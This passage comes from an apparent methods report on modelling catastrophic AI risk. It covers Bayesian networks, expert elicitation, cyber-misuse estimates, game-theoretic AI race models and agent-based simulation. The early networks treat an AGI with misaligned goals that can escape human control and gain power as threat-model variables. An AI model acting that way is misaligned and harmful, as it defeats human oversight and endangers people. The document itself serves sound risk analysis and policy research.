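| The AGI has misaligned goals | Design; users' understanding of the system | 80% if users don't understand the system, 60% if they do; 0 without a design |
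| The AGI can escape control | Design; users' understanding of the system | Same as for goals |
| The AGI has enough power | Design; levers | 100% with both, otherwise 0 |
| People have an incentive | Visibility of features; goals; escape; power | 80% if users can't see the features; 1% to 80% if they can |
| Someone builds AGI | Feasibility; design; incentive | 95% with an incentive, 50% without; 0 unless feasible and designed |
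| Catastrophe | Goals; escape; power; building; incentive | 95% with an incentive, 10% without; 0 unless the other four hold |

The 11 tables have 73 rows in total, whereas a full list of every combination of the variables would have 2,048. In 43 of the 73 rows, the probability must logically be zero, so someone has to estimate only the other 30.

The probabilities of the five variables without parents rise in a straight line to the values in the table by 2070 and continue to rise afterwards, and the uncertainty around each grows to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The probability tables for the other variables stay fixed over time, though their 25 non-zero entries are also uncertain. For each year, the software draws 10,000 sets of inputs from these ranges and solves the network for each set.

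The resulting probability of catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070 (±1.25 points, one standard deviation) and 6.53% by 2100 (±4.32). If someone builds AGI, these rise to 5.32% and 11.22%. In the model, the chance that someone builds AGI is 5.6% by 2043, 32% by 2070 and 58% by 2100.

We can check the 2070 figure by hand by multiplying the central values alone, which gives 1.6%. The network is useful because it accounts for how the events depend on each other. The separate probabilities are 44% for misaligned goals, 44% for escape, 13% for sufficient power and 32% for a finished AGI. Multiplying these as though they were independent gives 0.8%. The network gives 2.7% for all four together, mainly because all four require a viable design and the simple product counts that requirement four times.

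In the network, the years have no effect on one another. The calculation for 2070 combines the chance that someone has built AGI by then with how vulnerable the world is in 2070. But an AGI built in 2045 would have emerged when the world was as vulnerable as it was in 2045, and would have had 25 more years to do harm. Pilditch acknowledges a sequencing problem of this kind and suggests a dynamic network as future work.

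The inputs are also old. Both 65% figures draw on analyses from 2020 and 2021 by the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, and a forecaster who in 2026 expects AGI within ten or twenty years would reject the model's 5.6% for 2043. If we update only the timing, by treating feasibility and design as certain by 2070, the chance that someone builds AGI rises from 32% to 76%, but the probability of catastrophe reaches only 3.7%. It stays low because the probability of available levers is set at 20%. Pilditch's own range for that number extends to about 50%, and raising it to 50% as well gives a 9.3% probability of catastrophe. Pilditch recommends more research on this input because there are arguments for a wide range of values.

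Pilditch calls these results "optimally derived", given the stated assumptions. Once the arrows and tables are fixed, the rules of probability allow only one answer, and the software finds it. The figures of 1.6%, 3.7% and 9.3% are all optimal only in that sense. The margin of ±1.25 points covers doubt about the numbers in the tables but not about the arrows, which are open to dispute. For instance, no arrow runs from feasibility to incentive, although cheap computing could well make more people want to build AGI.

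Pilditch's tables use colours to separate entries that follow from logic, entries based on earlier analyses, and placeholders that no expert has yet examined. This is worth copying, because a platform would be much easier to judge if it showed what share of its answer depends on placeholders.

### Building networks from other people's arguments

Pilditch alone chose the structure. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project instead started from an argument that others had reviewed, Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the resulting model, which has roughly 150 objects and was built in Analytica, a program that displays models as influence diagrams. The user moves sliders for six propositions, such as whether advanced planning systems will be feasible and whether people will have strong incentives to build them,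 and sees the resulting probability of catastrophe.

The model also contains the estimates of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2022. Their median implies a 9.15% probability of catastrophe, but their estimates differ widely, so the MTAIR team fitted a distribution to the spread. About 10% of that distribution lies above a 17% probability of catastrophe, and about 5% lies above 27%. The team doubts that anyone could defend an expected utility calculated from a single pooled figure. A few reviewers supplied no usable figure because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem, and a distribution fitted over slider settings cannot include this structural uncertainty.

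Some people distrust long chains of argument and prefer an "outside view" based on similar cases or broad analogies. The MTAIR model lets the user set explicit weights for the two approaches, though these weights are also judgements. For example, if a user assigns a probability of 9.15% based on Carlsmith's argument, with weight 3, and 1% based on the outside view, with weight 1, the simple weighted average is 7.1%.

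Building such models by hand is slow. A follow-up project, AMTAIR, aims to have software extract the variables, arrows and probabilities from written arguments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis that presents AMTAIR, describes the task as finding the claims, the support each gives to others, the unstated assumptions and the expressions of doubt. The chapter lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument (0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65) and gives the overall risk as about 5%, but the probabilities multiply to 6.4%. Software that extracts these numbers should at least recompute the overall risk and flag a mismatch.

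### Getting probabilities from experts

Modellers lack data for most of the numbers in these tables, so they turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements from specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure based on the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the AI risk organisation SaferAI has used to model cyberattack risk.

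Experts first work alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each number, along with their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. They then discuss their reasons in a meeting led by skilled forecasters, and afterwards privately give a second estimate. The questions are conditional. For example, if a given coding task is the hardest that an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to develop a certain kind of malware?

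Collecting estimates for the network takes a lot of experts' time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. A single network with ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability required 50 estimates from each specialist, each with a range and a written reason, followed by a second round. At that rate, a platform covering pandemics, nuclear war and AI would occupy most of the world's relevant experts for a long time.

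Some mistakes in the numbers experts give are easy to catch. One of the nine experts gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value the study had supplied for attacks without it. In a separate test, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases. A reviewer of a model of human extinction would have far less evidence to draw on.

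The modeller can also check whether the numbers are consistent. The AMTAIR chapter reproduces a survey by McCaslin and colleagues (2024) in which experts put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17%. They also gave a 37% chance of a particular warning event by 2030, with a 31.6% chance of extinction if it occurs and 14.3% if it doesn't. Those three figures imply a 20.7% chance of extinction, not 17%. Group figures can be inconsistent even if each expert's answers are consistent, for example if each figure is a group median and the medians come from different people. A network can't contain both 17% and 20.7%, so the modeller has to go back to the experts or decide which figure to drop.

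The experts' answers then have to be pooled, and the result depends on whether we average them before or after calculating the attack's overall probability. For example, two experts might assess an attack with two necessary steps, with one giving each step a probability of 0.9 and the other giving each 0.1. If we average the answers for each step first, we get 0.5 twice, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.25. If we let each expert finish the calculation and then average, we get (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. SaferAI uses the second method, which keeps each expert's view intact. Each simulated draw picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's answers.

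Averaging experts' probabilities with equal weights gives the most alarmed expert a lot of influence. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the average is 25.5%. Averaging their log odds instead gives 9.1%. For rare catastrophes, where experts often differ by a factor of ten or more, the choice between these rules can affect the result more than any arrow in the network, so a platform should report both averages.

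### SaferAI's cyber networks

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each network calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 50 attackers make 20 attempts each per year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $127 million.

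The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access. Experts estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This keeps the questions manageable, but the network can't be used to calculate other conditional probabilities, such as how likely one tactic is to have succeeded given that another did. Where any one of several techniques would be enough, the network uses an OR gate with the leak set to zero, which leaves out any route in that the modellers haven't thought of. Anyone implementing the method should be careful with the AND formula printed in the methodology paper, because it gives a probability of 1 when none of the required steps has happened.

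The network represents AI capability with variables at the top, which record the hardest task an AI system can complete on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team compared a baseline without useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves both benchmarks. The October 2025 setting quickly became outdated. Cybench scores had already risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the time of the study.

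The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine networks, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increases across all the networks. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but these falls seem to be partly an artefact of how the team made the estimates. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one network, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the team had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists, and it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

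A narrower range can lower the expected damage even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline range is 0 to 200 with a best guess of 10, which gives a mean of 40. If the range with AI is 5 to 30, the mean falls to about 16, even though the best guess rises to 15.

On the one network where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the four factors are multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

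These networks estimate average losses over a single year, which is the harder limitation for someone building a catastrophe platform. Catastrophes lie in the extreme tail of the distribution, and Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the risk where that tail is fat and that modellers should treat that risk separately. The networks also leave out how defenders respond.

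### Networks and risk thresholds

Regulators in some industries set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules, which the SaferAI team cites as a model, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have mostly set limits on what their systems can do. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed these limits for cyberattacks and found that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm. Most describe an ability, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets, but don't specify how much damage would follow.

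Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to link evidence to estimates of risk. Test results, expert judgements and reports of real attacks would each inform different variables, and the estimate of risk would change as new evidence arrived. Their example is AI-assisted phishing, where the relevant changes include more convincing messages, better targeting and greater volume. They don't propose a specific threshold.

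Suppose a regulator set a limit of a 5% chance that AI adds more than $10 billion to a year's phishing losses. A company tests a new system, enters the score in the network and gets 2%, so it may release the system. But if simulated experts supplied the network's probability tables, a panel of human experts might have produced 10% for the same score. The rule would therefore have to specify who supplies the tables and how to pool their answers, as well as the 5% limit.

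## Modelling strategic choices as games

Pilditch's network has a variable for whether people have an incentive to build AGI, and someone has to supply its probability. In a game, each player's choice instead follows from what that player wants and expects the others to do. This is useful when a policy would change the incentives, because a probability estimated under the old incentives may no longer hold.

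### Players, moves, information and payoffs

The players should be the bodies that make the decision being modelled, such as governments for a treaty or companies for a release date. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between two states. It uses only two on the grounds that very few places have the necessary computing power and talent.

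They also give each state only two moves, to race or to pause, because they think governments decide this way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each player choose any speed from a full stop to a sprint, and change it at any time. The modeller must also decide what each player knows when it moves, since a player can't respond to progress that a rival has hidden.

A small change in the payoffs can change which outcomes are equilibria. In the first section's example, a state got 2 for racing alone and 3 if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. The only equilibrium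 is for both to race, although both would do better by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view of AI, partly because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser.

They advise readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their size. The order is enough to find these equilibria, but size matters when a player is unsure what its rival will do. In the first section's game, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If we raise the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 2.9, the order stays the same, but A now has to be 91% sure that B will hold back.

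### Choosing how to solve the game

A one-shot equilibrium suits a decision that all players make once, without seeing each other's choices. Roussel and colleagues use it to map when two states would pause. If uncontrolled superintelligence would be harmful enough, both pause. If the harm would be low and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, there is one region where both would pause if they trusted each other, and another where the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.

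A dynamic equilibrium suits players who watch and respond to each other over time. Each strategy specifies what the player would do in every situation that could arise, and no player can gain by abandoning its strategy in any of them, which rules out empty threats. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, strategies depend only on the current state of the game, such as who leads and by how much, so a simulation doesn't need to store the whole history.

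In evolutionary game theory, players copy others who are doing well instead of calculating their best strategy, and the modeller works out which strategies spread. This describes many companies learning from each other reasonably well, but it fits two superpowers poorly.

The method used to analyse a game can change which move looks best. In the AI race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to test language models as players, unsafe development has the higher payoff in any single round, whatever the rival does. But over the whole race, unsafe choices add to the winner's risk of a setback, so the best move depends on the level of risk and on how the rival is likely to respond.

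### The AI race model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory to a race for supremacy in some field of AI. The race takes *W* rounds at normal speed. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which reduces its payoff by *c*, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The teams share a small income *b* every round, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. A team that always skips the precautions loses everything with probability *p_r*, and one that skips them half the time runs half that risk.

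Teams can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. In each round there is also some chance that others discover a team's unsafe work, in which case the team loses that round's income.

Han and colleagues measure payoffs as averages per round. In one of their cases, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100, so the prize averages 100 a round at normal speed. The income of 4 and the safety cost of 1 are small enough to ignore. If *s* is 1.5, an unsafe team finishes in two-thirds of the time, and the prize averages 150 a round. If *p_r* is 0.6, the team keeps its winnings with probability 0.4, which gives these payoffs:

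| Team's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | About 0 |
| Always unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe teams get 50 each and two unsafe teams get 30 each, so safety is collectively better. In general, this is true when *B*/2*W* exceeds (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*. For *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 33%.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams to find out which strategy spreads. Occasionally a team compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)). The parameter β, the strength of selection, controls how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. If the other team earns 20 more, the chance of copying it is 88% when β is 0.1 and 55% when β is 0.01. Teams also sometimes switch strategy at random.

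In a large population, the strategy with the higher row total in the table takes over more easily. The safe row adds up to 50 and the unsafe row to 90, so unsafe development spreads. Safe development spreads only if *B*/2*W* exceeds (1 − *p_r*) × 3*sB*/2*W*. That requires *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% for *s* = 1.5. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leads to unsafe development even though every team would be better off if all were safe. Conditionally safe teams don't change the thresholds, because one slow round at the start is enough to lose them the race.

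In a one-shot game with the same payoffs, unsafe development is the best reply to an unsafe rival at almost any level of risk, because a safe team would get next to nothing. Safe development is the best reply to a safe rival once the risk, *p_r*, exceeds 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. At risks of 70% and 90% there are therefore two equilibria, all safe and all unsafe. Imitation leads to the unsafe one at 70% and the safe one at 90%.

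### When the thresholds hold

Both thresholds assume a large prize that can be won soon. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 a round, and the regular income matters much more. With no chance of discovery, safe teams then earn 1 a round and unsafe teams earn 2 × (1 − *p_r*), so teams are collectively better off being safe only when the risk is above 50%. But conditionally safe teams displace unsafe ones once the risk reaches 25%. Between 25% and 50%, teams are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. They base that conclusion on the developers' payoffs alone, without counting harm to anyone else.

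The lower threshold of 33% also depends on averaging payoffs by round, which makes the same prize worth more if it comes sooner. If we count the total prize instead, safe development is collectively better at any risk above zero, and imitation favours unsafe development at risks up to 67%.

The upper threshold rises with the number of teams because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins the race. For five teams, the threshold is 94%.

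For catastrophic risk, the most important assumption is that a disaster wipes out only the unsafe team's winnings. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, justify this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That is plausible for a faulty product but not for a global catastrophe. The 2019 analysis includes a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff, but the thresholds for a large, early prize don't change, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no payoff left to lose.

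If a disaster instead lowers each team's payoff by a further 100, in the table's units, and *p_r* is 0.6, we subtract 60 from every cell in which at least one team is unsafe. The safe row becomes 50 and −60, totalling −10, and the unsafe row becomes 0 and −30, totalling −30. Imitation now favours safety at a risk of 60%. This result assumes that teams imitate on the basis of expected losses, although no team can learn from a rival's extinction.

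### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the more often they had chosen unsafe moves, the more likely this was, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

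Under the original thresholds, unsafe development would spread at 60% and safe development at 90%. The experiment had somewhat different rules, so the thresholds don't apply exactly, but we would still expect more caution at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two levels. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

In exploratory analyses of 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Players who fell behind also tended to choose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. These patterns need testing on new data, because the researchers looked for them after their planned comparisons failed.

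Fernández Domingos and Han then added a strategy that starts unsafe and afterwards copies the rival. Their evolutionary model reproduced the small difference between 60% and 90%, but it fitted best with more random switching and with β at 0.01, compared with 2 in their reference case. So payoffs seem to guide people much less than the standard version assumes. *Humans Are More Diverse* warns that games played by language models, which a platform builder might use in place of an evolutionary model, are not samples from an evolving population.

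### Two models of a shared catastrophe

Two recent models in which a catastrophe hurts both players reach quite different conclusions about restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and ends the race. With probability π the system is safe and has a value *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise, each state loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

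Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A state prefers to lead if *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region".

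For example, if π = 0.8, *I* = 10, *S* = 0 and *D* = 100, a state prefers to lead once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds 37.5. If *V* is 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each state would rather deploy first. If *D* rises to 1,000, the threshold for preferring to lead stays at 12.5, but the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to 262.5. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range of *V* in which states deploy at an expected loss.

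The cancellation is exact only if each state believes the other's system would be as safe as its own. If *D* is 100 and a state estimates its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, its threshold for leading falls from 12.5 to zero. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. If the estimates are reversed, the threshold is 28.6, and fear of catastrophe does restrain the state.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that both states wait to deploy. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research. With *V* at 30 and *D* at 100, if both states wait until π reaches 0.95 and then have an equal chance of deploying first, each can expect a gain of 4.25, compared with a loss of 6 from leading now. Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a state has to take its rival's acceleration as given. In an earlier RAND model, where states choose before the race starts, restraint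 can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Koh let players slow down during the race. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Firms that stay level with safety research are "pacing".

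The equilibria depend on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. When the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain pacing, but racing regardless of the situation is no longer an equilibrium.

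In a worked case from Fudenberg and Koh, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, and both equilibria exist. Per unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth 0.400 and racing together forever is worth 0.345, so both firms do better if both pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down for a while gets only 0.340 if its rival never does, slightly less than from racing, so it will pace only if it expects its rival to pace too.

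These rates have no natural unit of time. If firms discount future profits by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 means one unit is 30 years. The effective hazard is then 3% a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If we put a constant hazard into Fudenberg and Koh's formula for hidden progress, firms can sustain pacing with a detection delay of up to about 18 years at a hazard of 3% a year, but only 2.6 years at 2%. These delays are long because profits in the example grow by just 3.3% a year when both firms race. If profits grew faster, firms would have to detect cheating much sooner.

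The main differences between the two models are these:

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Deploy once, with no way back | Choose a speed at every moment |
| Effect of holding back | The rival deploys at the same risk | Safety research can catch up, and the rival may slow down too |
| Prize | Nearly everything goes to the winner | Both firms earn profits throughout |
| Loss in a catastrophe | *D* for each state, of any size | All of both firms' future profits |

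Fudenberg and Koh do not vary the size of the catastrophe separately, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. The models differ mainly in whether one player's restraint can reduce the danger. Tan's assumptions fit a final, irreversible decision with a rival ready to act immediately, while those of Fudenberg and Koh fit years of development in which companies watch each other.

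A platform that covers decades may need both, but it can't solve the two stages separately, because players who expect a sprint at the end have less reason to hold back earlier.

### A nuclear crisis

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and gets a payoff of about zero, so the expected loss from catastrophe appears only in the attacker's payoff. A first strike is attractive only if its value exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. With the earlier numbers, this threshold rises from 37.5 to 262.5 as *D* rises from 100 to 1,000, so the prospect of a worse war helps deter a first strike.

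Waiting is safe only if the other side waits too, and leaders in a crisis may doubt that it will. In a simple game with invented payoffs, each side gets 0 if both wait and −80 if both strike. If only one strikes, the victim gets −100 and the attacker gets −60, because the victim's surviving weapons hit back. Both sides waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both sides striking. A side should wait if it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is below 75%.

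If the weapons are easier to destroy, so that a lone attacker gets −20 instead of −60, the equilibria are the same but the threshold falls to 50%. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 10%, then receive a warning that has a 90% chance of occurring during a real attack and a 5% chance otherwise. Their estimate rises to 67%. They would then strike if the enemy's weapons were vulnerable but wait if those weapons were well protected.

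This game could supply a launch decision that responds to policy, which the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues lacks. Protecting weapons better would make a false alarm less dangerous, even if alarms were just as frequent. The game is still too simple, because it leaves out a further reason to fear an attack, which is that each side knows the other may receive a false alarm.

### Objections and replies

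A game with several equilibria does not determine which one will occur. Roussel and colleagues say that their method identifies stable outcomes but does not predict which one the players will choose. Evolutionary models select an outcome, but only by assuming a particular process of imitation. It is safer for a platform to simulate each equilibrium separately and show how the overall risk changes with the probability assigned to each. Choosing the equilibrium that everyone prefers would assume that the players already trust each other.

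Another objection is that modellers invent the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. In support, they cite surveys of AI researchers, including median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction and a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes, but they chose 15% themselves from within this range. The surveys asked about the overall risk from AI, not the extra risk from racing.

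Modellers usually show results for many parameter values at once. Roussel and colleagues vary the cost of catastrophe and the gap between the states, and Han and colleagues vary speed and risk. Modellers can also estimate payoffs by simulation.

Varying the numbers does not help if the model uses the wrong game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that existing models of AI development mostly assume a winner-takes-all arms race and neglect the social context. Developers might instead share safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits. In Tan's model, giving the follower 40% of the value would raise the threshold for leading from 12.5 to 62.5.

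Treating a state as one player is also questionable, because a government may want to pause while its companies want to race. Such divisions can exist even if only two states have enough computing power and talent. The modeller can make the government and its companies separate players, but this adds payoffs to estimate and usually produces more equilibria.

Over several decades, the players will change. Suppose each of two states gets a new government every five years, and each new government has a 10% chance of being one that will race regardless of what its rival does. Over 30 years, the two states will have twelve new governments between them, and there is a 72% chance that at least one will be of this kind.

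The damage a reckless government causes depends on the other side's strategy. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, but under that rule a single reckless government would end restraint permanently. Under their more forgiving Markov strategy, if one player gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and both can then return to pacing as long as safety research has not fallen too far behind.

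## Building the agent-based model

We can solve a game between two states on paper, but forty laboratories with different rivals and different luck are too many. In an agent-based model, we instead give each laboratory a rule for how to act and simulate the results on a computer.

### Agents, rules and the order of events

The agents in the first section's example are forty laboratories, two ministries and an inspectorate. Each agent has attributes, which are the facts about it that the simulation tracks. A laboratory's attributes are a list of its rivals and the number of months it tests a new system before release. An attribute is worth including only if some rule uses it.

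A rule determines what an agent does based on what it knows. Suppose every laboratory starts with six months of testing and cuts one month whenever a rival announced a result in the previous month. Each laboratory announces a result about once every two years, a chance of 1 in 24 each month. These numbers are invented.

The contact network determines which laboratories react to which others. A laboratory that watches four rivals sees an announcement in 16% of months, and its six-month testing period falls to zero in a little over three years. If it watches all 39 other laboratories, it sees an announcement in 81% of months, and the testing period falls to zero in just over seven months.

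One simulated year might look like this:

```
for each month of the year:
    news = results announced last month
    for each laboratory:
        if a rival's result is in news and tests > 0:
            tests = tests - 1
    for each laboratory:
        if random() < 1/24:
            announce a result
            if random() < accident_risk(tests):
                record an accident
    inspectorate picks one laboratory at random
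        and resets its tests to 6
if there was an accident this year:
    each ministry signs a treaty with probability q
    if both sign, inspections double from next year
save the state of every agent
```

A thirty-year run repeats this block thirty times. The forty laboratories announce about twenty results a year. If the risk of an accident is 0.1% per result after six months of testing and 1% after none, the expected number of accidents is 0.02 a year at first and 0.2 once laboratories stop testing. One inspection a month reaches each laboratory every 40 months on average. These inspections slow the decline in testing if each laboratory has four rivals, but have little effect if each has 39.

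The order of events needs care, so in the pseudocode all laboratories react to last month's news. If they reacted in turn to the current month's news, laboratories later in the list would always know more than earlier ones, simply because of their position.

Random draws decide when results and accidents happen. The modeller should record the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that anyone can repeat a run exactly. Giving each process its own sequence also helps. Otherwise, one extra inspection would shift every later draw, and the difference in results between two policies would partly come from different random draws.

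### Documenting the model

Another team should be able to rebuild the model from its description. The usual format is the ODD protocol, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details, which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, updated for the second time. It has seven elements:

| Element | What it would contain for the forty laboratories |
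|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question about safety testing, and the real-world patterns the model should reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | The agents and their attributes; monthly steps for 30 years |
| Process overview and scheduling | The pseudocode above |
| Design concepts | Which results emerge from the agents' decisions and which the modeller imposed |
| Initialisation | Six months of testing each; each laboratory's rivals at the start |
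| Input data | Outside data read in during a run, such as the price of computing power (none here) |
| Submodels | The formula for the accident risk and the source of its numbers |

Grimm and colleagues consider the distinction between imposed and emergent processes the most important of the design concepts. In this example, the collapse of testing emerges only in a weak sense, because the modeller imposed the rule that competition can never increase testing.

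A typical ODD description runs to five or ten pages, and many are still too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think this happens because modellers describe the model in their heads, and their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020), a supplement on shorter versions, recommends writing the full description first and summarising it afterwards.

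### The AI race on a network

The race model by Han and colleagues uses a fully mixed population, in which every team competes with every other and can copy any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same race on networks, where a team competes with and copies only its neighbours. Each team's strategy is either always safe or always unsafe, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all its races.

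They tried two main kinds of network. In a square lattice of 1,024 teams, each team has four neighbours. In a scale-free network of 1,000 teams, the average is also about four neighbours, but most teams have only a few links while a few hubs have very many. For the scale-free networks, they generated ten examples of each type and ran the model 25 times on each example, with each run lasting 10,000 generations.

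The lattice made almost no difference. On scale-free networks, unsafe development became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk, though it fell only a little where the risk was low. In the earlier example, imitation led to unsafe development against everyone's interest when the risk was between 33% and 78%. Scale-free networks narrowed this range by lowering its upper end, but did not eliminate it. Unsafe development fell further in networks where a team's neighbours were often neighbours of each other.

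Hubs seem to matter because their neighbours copy them, which changes what the hubs earn. At a risk of 50%, two safe teams earn about 50 each from their race, and two unsafe teams about 37.5 each. When an unsafe team races a safe one, it earns 75 and the safe team almost nothing. A hub with 40 neighbours, half of them safe, therefore earns 1,000 if it is safe and 2,250 if it is unsafe. Both are far more than a team with four neighbours can earn, so the neighbours copy the hub. Once they all have, a safe hub earns 2,000 and an unsafe one only 1,500. If a safe hub and an unsafe hub are linked, the unsafe one will then probably copy the safe one.

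This depends on a hub collecting a separate prize from every race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results went back to roughly those of the fully mixed population. Adding up prizes makes sense for a company competing in forty markets, but little sense for a single race to superintelligence, where having more rivals doesn't bring more prizes.

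Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced the best-connected teams, the hubs, to always act safely. In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe development among the other teams. In very long races, converting only the largest hub, one team out of 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. Converting 10% of a fully mixed population had very little effect. The model assumes that teams copy a more successful neighbour almost without fail, but the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to respond to payoffs much more loosely. A regulator may therefore need to control more than a few companies.

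### A pandemic model

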